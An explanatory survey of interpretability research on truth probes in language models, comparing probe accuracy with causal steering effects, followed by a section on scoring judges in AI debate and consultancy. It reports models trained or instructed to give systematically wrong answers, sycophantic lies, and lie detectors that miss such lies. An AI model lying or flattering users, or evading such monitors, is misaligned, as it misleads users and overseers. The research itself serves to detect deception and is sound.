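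A linear truth probe classifies a statement as true if its score, w·x + b, is positive, where x is the model's activation for that statement. The score depends on how far x lies along the direction defined by the weights w. Accuracy measures how often the resulting classifications are correct. To measure causal effect, researchers shift the activation along that direction and observe how the model's behavior changes.

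### Accuracy on new statements

In the basic accuracy test, Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on 80 per cent of a dataset and tested it on the rest. Each dataset followed a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so a probe could score well by picking up anything that happened to distinguish true statements from false ones in that template.

Out-of-distribution tests are harder because they use statements of a different kind from those the probe was trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on translations of Spanish words, number comparisons, negated statements, and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". On the larger models, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95 per cent accurate on the Spanish translations.

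Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting probable text. True statements about cities are usually more probable than false ones, but the reverse holds for negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the likely next word is "France", which makes the statement false. They trained other probes to recognise whether a text ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes separated true from false statements well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. The activations therefore contained information about truth that probability does not explain.

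But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not tell a probe for truth from a probe for what people commonly believe.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task from its training labels, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

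Hewitt and Liang called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network was only 0.1 points better at the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech in an accessible way. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy might come from individual words being easier to identify there.

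Later researchers also disputed this metric. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that giving every word a fixed random label creates a fairly trivial task that doesn't much resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

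Testing a truth probe on a new topic gives some of the same protection, because memorised facts about cities don't help with Spanish vocabulary. But the probe could still pass by detecting some other feature that correlates with truth on both topics.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that a truth probe could fail badly after passing a test on new topics. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small neural networks, and trained them on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model's activations for statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They then tested the probes on a topic left out of training, and on negated versions of its statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy for one of the three layers they tried.

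| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 0.821 | 0.766 |
| Negated statements | 0.373 | 0.460 |
| Negated statements, after more training | 0.568 | 0.629 |

Guessing would score about 0.5. A probe unaffected by "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so an accuracy of 0.82 on the originals would become about 0.18 on the negations. The probes scored higher than 0.18, but they were clearly relying on something other than truth, perhaps how closely the words in a statement are associated.

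For the last row, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic. The probes had now seen the relevant facts and examples of negation, but still did only slightly better than guessing.

This result, from an accuracy test without any intervention, was strong evidence against those probes but weaker evidence that truth probes in general must fail. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data made linear probes more accurate on negated Spanish translations. *Truth is Universal* later described a classifier, built to address the negation problem, that was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe.

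### Probes trained without labels

Labels are a problem if a model knows things that people do not. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, tries to find a truth probe without them. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", with activations x⁺ and x⁻. The probe assigns each a probability p of being true, and training minimises

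[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than knowledge would meet these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Shed" and half with "Banana". A probe could give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every "Shed" question, and the reverse for every "Banana" question. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the best possible score, even though the probe has learned nothing about the answers.

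The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment. They added one of the two words at random to prompts about film reviews and used activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods fell to 50 per cent accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly.

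A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers on texts about companies, although they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights. Two simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate in that experiment.

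Farquhar and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well throughout, so the failure was specific to searching without labels. They also cautioned that a probe that predicts Alice's opinion in the first Alice experiment might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matches the one in the answer.

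### Removing information from the activations

All these tests measure what a probe can extract, which may be information that the model never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing the information and watching the model's behaviour. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and erased the direction it had found. For a single direction w of length one, the erased activation is

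h′ = h − (w·h)w

They then trained another probe on what remained, erased its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If the model needs the property, it should now do worse at its own task.

Erasing directions could damage a model regardless of what those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also erased the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results for four of the six properties they tested in BERT, an early language model from Google. Before erasure, BERT predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy.

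| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions erased | Word prediction after erasing the property (%) | After erasing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly accurately, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing part-of-speech information clearly made them worse. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the erasure removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage.

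Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but one clear exception is enough to show that an accurate probe does not guarantee that the model uses the property. Erasure also tests only whether the model needs the property at the edited layer. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them at the layer they edited.

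### The normalised indirect effect

Researchers can also push activations along a direction instead of erasing it. Li and colleagues did this as LLaMA-7B generated answers, adding a multiple of a "truthful" direction to activations in the parts of the model where probes were most accurate. They scored the answers for being both true and informative, so that a model could not succeed by refusing to comment. The score was 30.5 per cent without the edit, 34.8 per cent with the direction the probe had learned, and 42.3 per cent with the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. The difference-in-means direction also disturbed the model's ordinary text predictions more than the probe's direction did.

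Marks and Tegmark made a more systematic comparison on LLaMA-2 models. To find where to intervene, they copied activations from a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada") into the model's processing of a false one that named Chicago instead. Activations at the end of the statement affected whether the model called it true, so they edited those.

In the main experiment, the model saw two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new translation to label. Let PD be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Marks and Tegmark averaged it over true statements (PD⁺), over false statements (PD⁻), and over false statements after adding the probe's direction to the activations (PD⁻\*). They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

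NIE = (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose PD is 0.7 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, and the edit raises PD for the false statements to 0.1. The NIE is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, so the edit has closed half the gap. An NIE of 0 means the edit had no effect, while an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the opposite experiment, the researchers subtract the direction from true statements and swap the roles of true and false in the formula.

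The table gives each probe's NIE for making false statements look true (column "F→T") and true statements look false (column "T→F"). None of the probes was trained on Spanish translations.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, F→T | 13B, T→F | 70B, F→T | 70B, T→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
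| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
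| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes all classified the Spanish translations with similar accuracy, but their causal effects differed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means probes had a much larger causal effect than logistic regression probes, whatever the training data. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this gap mostly disappeared, and among probes trained on cities alone, logistic regression had a slightly larger effect on average.

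Accuracy and causal effect could move in opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark found that adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on the Spanish translations but reduced their causal effect on the 13B model, and they could not explain why.

The last two rows show that a high NIE doesn't prove that a probe has found a truth direction either. Difference in means trained on likely and unlikely text gave a poor truth classifier, yet its NIEs on the 13B model were 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish translations, so pushing the model towards "probable" may have had much the same effect as pushing it towards "true".

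### Why equally accurate probes can have different effects

Marks and Tegmark explained the gap between the two kinds of probe with a diagram of hypothetical data. The same idea works with a small numerical example. Suppose each activation has only two entries. Truth, t, is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Another feature, b, is 0.5 or −0.5 and has nothing to do with truth. The activation is

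x = t(1, 0) + b(1, 1) = (t + b, b)

The model represents truth along (1, 0), but the other feature also affects the first entry. Logistic regression learns the direction (1, −1), which removes this interference because x₁ − x₂ is exactly t. The difference in means is (2, 0), because b averages to zero among both true and false statements. A probe using that direction reads t + b, which always has the same sign as t, so both probes are perfectly accurate.

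Suppose a researcher wants to make a false statement look true to the model. Adding (2, 0) changes t from −1 to 1 and leaves b unchanged. For logistic regression, Marks and Tegmark's scaling gives an edit of (1, −1), which equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). This also changes t from −1 to 1, but it lowers b by 1, sometimes to −1.5, a value the model never normally produces. If the model's later layers compute truth from the first entry alone, the logistic regression edit has half the effect, because it raises that entry by 1 instead of 2. If they subtract the second entry from the first, as logistic regression does, both edits have their full effect.

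A direction can therefore work well for reading a feature but poorly for changing it. In this example, the low causal effect of the logistic regression direction would not rule out that the model used the information the probe detected.

The advantage of difference in means depends on the data. If b were more common among true statements, the difference in means would include it too. If b were much larger, the probe that reads t + b would start to misclassify statements.

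The scaling also makes the logistic regression edit shorter, with a length of about 1.4 in the example compared with 2, which could explain part of the gap in the table. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used edits of equal length on the 13B model and still found a smaller effect for logistic regression, so length is probably not the whole explanation. However, they measured a different outcome. They moved a premise along the probe's direction and recorded how the probe then rated a conclusion that depended on it.

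### The "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For addition problems, for example, the model treated a sum as correct for Bob if its first digit was one too high.

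Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored each probe on a scale where 0 matched the performance of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 1 matched that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression scored 0.68 and difference in means 0.69, while the best method, logistic regression on pairs of contrasting answers, scored 0.75. The probes could often recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. That result may not extend to other kinds of lying. *Did you lie*, a later evaluation, reports that detectors based on activations were much less accurate on models trained to lie.

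For the causal test, Mallen and colleagues reflected each activation to the opposite side of the probe's boundary:

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

where μ is the average activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. Reflecting along the difference in means changed the models' answers much more than reflecting along the logistic regression direction, even though the two probes had been almost equally good at recovering the truth. The result extends Marks and Tegmark's finding to other models and a different kind of edit.

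The effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where difference-in-means probes transferred best from Alice to Bob. In early layers, edits along any of the directions had erratic effects, probably because the edits produced activations unlike any the model normally processes. Mallen and colleagues thought later layers might also have amplified small disturbances from the edits. If so, a weak effect could reflect the model's fragility rather than a badly chosen direction.

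## Must a truth probe be causal, or only accurate?

Whether a truth probe must be causal depends on what it is for. A lie detector can work without affecting the model's answers, as long as it is accurate on kinds of lies that its training data did not include. A direction used to steer a model must affect its answers, though it can be a poor classifier. Anyone who claims that a probe reads what a model believes needs evidence of both accuracy and causal effect, and even that is not enough to establish the claim.

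Defenders of a probe can therefore object to either metric. If an accurate probe fails to steer the model, they can reply that they only wanted a monitor. This reply is usually sound, although some accurate probes also fail as monitors. If a direction steers the model but misclassifies new statements, they can reply that it is the representation the model uses. That reply is weaker, because causal tests can mislead too.

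### Accurate probes that steer badly

The best direction for detecting truth is usually not the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in three language models. They tried a series of directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means between true and false statements, Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. With a very large λ, this is simply the difference in means. With a smaller λ, the direction gives less weight to whatever varies for reasons other than truth, which can make it a better classifier.

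They set the strength of each edit so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. This meant that a direction could not score higher just by disturbing the model more, an effect that might have explained part of the gap Marks and Tegmark found between their probes. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

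Multiplying the ideal classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the difference in means. In the earlier example with activations (t + b, b), the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Multiplying it by the logistic regression direction (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the direction along which that model represents truth. If a probe's weights fail to steer a model, researchers can multiply them by the covariance matrix and try the resulting direction before concluding that the model does not use the information.

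An edit can also fail because the test is weak. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction that identified the truth perfectly but had no consistent effect when researchers pushed the activations along it. The pushes were small, at most 8.6 per cent of the activations' typical size. The model had also given no truthful answers in that setting before the edit, so the test could only have detected an increase in them.

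These results support the monitor reply, but an accurate probe can still be a bad lie detector. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

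A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on every one. This shows that a general truth direction exists in the activations, but the probe could still fail on kinds of lies that nobody thought to include. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible, and warn that developers can never be sure they have covered everything.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

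Tiwari and colleagues examined one truth probe, from *Truth is Universal*. They used it on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to give wrong answers about whether statements were true. The probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's score into contributions from 16,384 latents:

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

where h is the activation, w the probe's direction, fᵢ the strength of latent i and dᵢ that latent's direction. They ranked the latents by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for answering "True" over "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of what the probe reads is not what the output is most sensitive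 to.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of latents from the activations and counted how often the answer changed. Removing latents on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of answers (with 54 latents removed), compared with 6 per cent for latents that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. The table compares sets of 16 and also shows the effect on the probe's own score.

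| What the researchers removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 latents chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 latents on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 latents the output is most sensitive to | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 random latents | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The gap was smaller when they ranked the latents on half the statements and tested on the other half. Removing shared latents then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only latents changed 8.5 per cent.

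Removing the probe's full direction changed 18.1 per cent of the model's answers, more than removing any of the sets of 16 latents. *Decodability is not Causality* therefore supports a narrower claim than its title suggests, which is that researchers can't tell from a probe's weights alone which latents affect the model's answers. A latent can align closely with the probe but hardly ever be active, which is why choosing latents by both alignment and activity worked much better.

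Removing 16 shared latents changed some of the model's answers but did not make it honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues explain that these latents carry evidence for "True", so removing them pushes answers towards "False" whether or not the statement is true. The imbalance is partly due to the model having answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the edit. Even so, the edit flipped 12 per cent of the original "True" answers and only 4 per cent of the "False" ones.

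Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of the main experiment because the latents it ranked highest depended too much on the training settings. The top 30 latents with a strong penalty on large weights had almost no overlap with the top 30 without one, although training accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or above. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore rely on quite different latents. The main results come from one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

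### Directions that steer but classify badly

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found a direction with the opposite problem. They tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the causal test, they stopped partway through a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and moved the activation forwards or backwards along a probe's direction. They measured how each move changed the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to truth is

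β₃ = (Δ⁺_correct − Δ⁻_correct) − (Δ⁺_random − Δ⁻_random)

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes after moving forwards and backwards. Subtracting the result for the random ending removes any effect that the edit has on all text alike. They divided the size of β₃ by the unexplained variation in the measurements, so that they could compare different models.

The probe from *Truth is Universal* scored 0.411, close to the 0.439 of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's new probe. But it was much worse at classifying statements, especially on unfamiliar topics. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad concluded that its direction affects the model but is too noisy to generalise.

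However, the accuracy test included statements about invented places, medicines and words, for which the right label was "neither true nor false". This put the older probe at a disadvantage, because it had learned only to separate true from false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave it a way to answer "neither", but it still often confidently labelled these statements as true or false. That is a serious fault in a monitor, because people will ask models about things the models know nothing about. The failure is weaker evidence about whether the direction represents truth in statements the model does understand.

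Difference in means had the weakest causal effect, at 0.155, although it had done best in most of Marks and Tegmark's tests. Those tests measured how the model labelled complete statements, while the newer score is based on which ending the model makes more likely. A probe's causal score can therefore depend on the behaviour being measured. The newer score also does not depend on the sign of β₃, so a direction that made correct endings less likely could score as well as one that made them more likely.

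Ying and colleagues found that general truth directions were worse for steering than specific ones. To separate the two types of direction, they trained a probe on all kinds of statement, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this several times. They then trained new probes on the remaining activations, using one kind of statement at a time. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions, the specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes shift the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 and 7 per cent, too little to change most answers.

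Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. They also caution that the steering test used only factual questions, which suited most of the specific directions, whereas the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. A test on sycophantic answers might have ranked the directions differently.

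### How reliable are causal tests?

Two causal tests can disagree about the same direction. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, linear probes recovered the prompt-supported answer at least 96.9 per cent of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time.

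Ding and Zhang then edited a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared its predictions for pairs of prompts with the cause and effect swapped. Erasing the answer direction reduced the difference between those predictions by 96 per cent, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But pushing the activations along the answer direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers.

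A researcher who ran only the erasure would call the direction causal, while one who ran only the push would probably call it irrelevant. The results are compatible because information can be necessary for the model to compare two prompts without being sufficient to determine its answer.

An intervention may also fail to make the change researchers intended. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. They edited BERT's information about whether the subject was singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to check the result. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed or removed that information. Selectivity measures how well it preserved information about the other noun, "keys". Reliability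 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives each method's score at its most reliable setting in BERT's final layer.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving activations across linear probes' boundaries (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Changing activations to fool a small neural network (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Repeatedly erasing linear directions (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
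| Erasing a small set of directions at once (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Elazar and colleagues had used repeated erasure to test which information BERT depends on. If erasure is as incomplete as Canby and colleagues found, a model could keep working because much of the information is still there. But Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores could also come from the probes that checked the edits, which were not trained on erased activations and may have misclassified them. Their experiment also covers only one older model and one point of grammar.

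Canby and colleagues had to rely on accurate probes to decide whether an intervention had worked. Researchers need a way to check what an intervention changed, so causal tests cannot fully replace tests of accuracy.

### The "interpretability illusion"

An edit can produce exactly the intended output and still mislead researchers about how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and demonstrated it with a very small network. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

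0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could change the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces the part of the activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on x = 5. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5. The edit worked by switching on the second unit, which normally does nothing, and left the third unit unchanged. The researcher could therefore be wrong to conclude from the output that the network uses this direction to carry the input.

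Makelov and colleagues reported similar cases in GPT-2, including one in a part of the model that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They did not reject this kind of intervention, and they also showed a case where it found a direction the model does use. They supported that finding with separate evidence about how the model performs the task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion" and to Makelov and colleagues' test for one. The test discards the part of a direction that later weights ignore, then checks whether the edit becomes much less effective. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test wrongly rejected that direction.

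Their calculation depends on whether they rescale what is left of the direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives an output of 2.6 and so looks better than the correct one. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to length one, which makes both directions give 5. The test cannot identify the misleading direction in this network either way.

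The two teams also scored the GPT-2 edits differently. Makelov and colleagues measured how far an edit reduced the model's preference for the original name over the alternative. Wu and colleagues preferred counting how often the model's answer changed as predicted. One direction scored 46.7 per cent on the preference metric but 4.2 per cent on the count. Wu and colleagues pointed out that an edit could lower the probability of the original name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and score about 50 per cent on the preference metric without changing the answer. By their standard, the direction had hardly worked, so there was little apparent success to call an illusion.

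This weakens the GPT-2 example but not the small network, where the edit succeeds completely. That edit shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses the direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction for steering in general. A successful edit identifies a "control handle", and researchers need more evidence, such as transfer to new data, before they can say that the model represents the concept.

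### Do causal directions generalise better?

Arguably, even someone who only wants a detector should prefer causal features. If a model uses a feature to reach its answers, the feature should stay informative wherever the model solves the problem in the same way. A feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data might not do so in other data.

The main evidence for this comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether a model's answers would be correct on five tasks. In one, the model judged whether an item's price fell within a range, and the unfamiliar version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. They knew which part of the activations carried the key intermediate result, and copied that part from a new question into questions the model had already answered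 correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new question, they predicted that the answer was right. On unfamiliar data, this improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

The method needs at least a partial account of how the model does the task, and researchers do not have a comparable account of how models handle truth in general. Predicting mistakes is also different from detecting lies.

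Other evidence, however, suggests that strong causal effects and good generalisation do not always occur together. Ying and colleagues' general direction was accurate across many kinds of statement but made steering worse. The probe from *Truth is Universal* had a strong causal effect in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's tests but transferred poorly. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared two kinds of vector for steering a model towards a task such as giving antonyms. "Function vectors" had larger effects than "concept vectors" when the examples used to make them had the same format as the test, but concept vectors transferred better between languages and question formats.

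A model may use different features in different settings, so a feature that is causal in one may be useless in another. The argument therefore gives researchers a reason to try causal features in a detector, but they would still have to test the detector on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

### What it takes to show that a model believes something

The claim that a probe reads a model's beliefs is more demanding than a claim about detection or steering. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

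- **Accuracy:** the probe's readings are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the readings fit together logically. If the probe rates "Paris is in France" as true, it should rate "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a statement should make no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the activations works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
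- **Use:** the model uses the representation as a belief when it decides what to output.

Accuracy is not enough because researchers can only test it on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe might instead detect whether a statement is "true and easy to verify online". Requiring coherence as well does not solve this, since what most people in a particular culture believe may also be fairly coherent. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model could represent truth differently in each subject, but a probe would then be little help on subjects it was not trained on.

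Use is the hardest to test. If researchers change a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know that the next verb should change from "are" to "is". A belief has no such fixed effect on behaviour, because the output also depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one could hold the same belief and give opposite answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test than asking a model for a true-or-false label. The model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

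Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's new probe meets more of these criteria than the others they tested. It classified ordinary and negated statements and transferred to new topics, and edits based on it affected which endings the models preferred. But their statements all described simple relations between two things, and they did not test whether the edits changed the models' practical advice.

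## What have judges' accuracy and calibration shown about debate?

Debate has helped most when the debaters could show the judge information that the judge lacked. When judges could already see the whole problem, debate did better than consultancy in some experiments and worse in others, depending on the judge and on how the researchers ran the consultancy. Human judges have been better calibrated with debate. There is less evidence about AI judges, but it suggests they are overconfident, so scoring them by calibration instead of accuracy is unlikely to make debate's poor results look better.

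### How to score a judge

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, regardless of how confident the judge was. A well-calibrated judge who states a confidence of 0.70 on many questions is right on about 70 per cent of them.

The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration. Let p be the probability a judge gives to the chosen answer, and let y be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better. Suppose two judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, but one always states 0.70 and the other always states 0.95. Their scores are

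0.7 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.21

0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.27

Someone who knew nothing and always answered 0.50 would score 0.25, which is better than the overconfident judge. That person would also be perfectly calibrated if right half the time, so good calibration alone does not make a judge useful.

In some experiments, the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. Let a be the number of right answers accepted, b the number of wrong answers accepted, c the number of right answers rejected and d the number of wrong answers rejected. The F1 for right answers is 2a/(2a + b + c), the F1 for wrong answers is 2d/(2d + b + c), and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 80 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.44, because the F1 for wrong answers is zero.

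### Assigned and open consultancy

In assigned consultancy, researchers tell the AI system which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to defend.

The choice of assigned or open consultancy as the baseline can decide whether debate looks useful. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 90 per cent of questions and the judge always believes it. The judge will be right 50 per cent of the time in assigned consultancy and 90 per cent of the time in open consultancy. A debate that produced 80 per cent accuracy would beat assigned consultancy by 30 percentage points and lose to open consultancy by 10.

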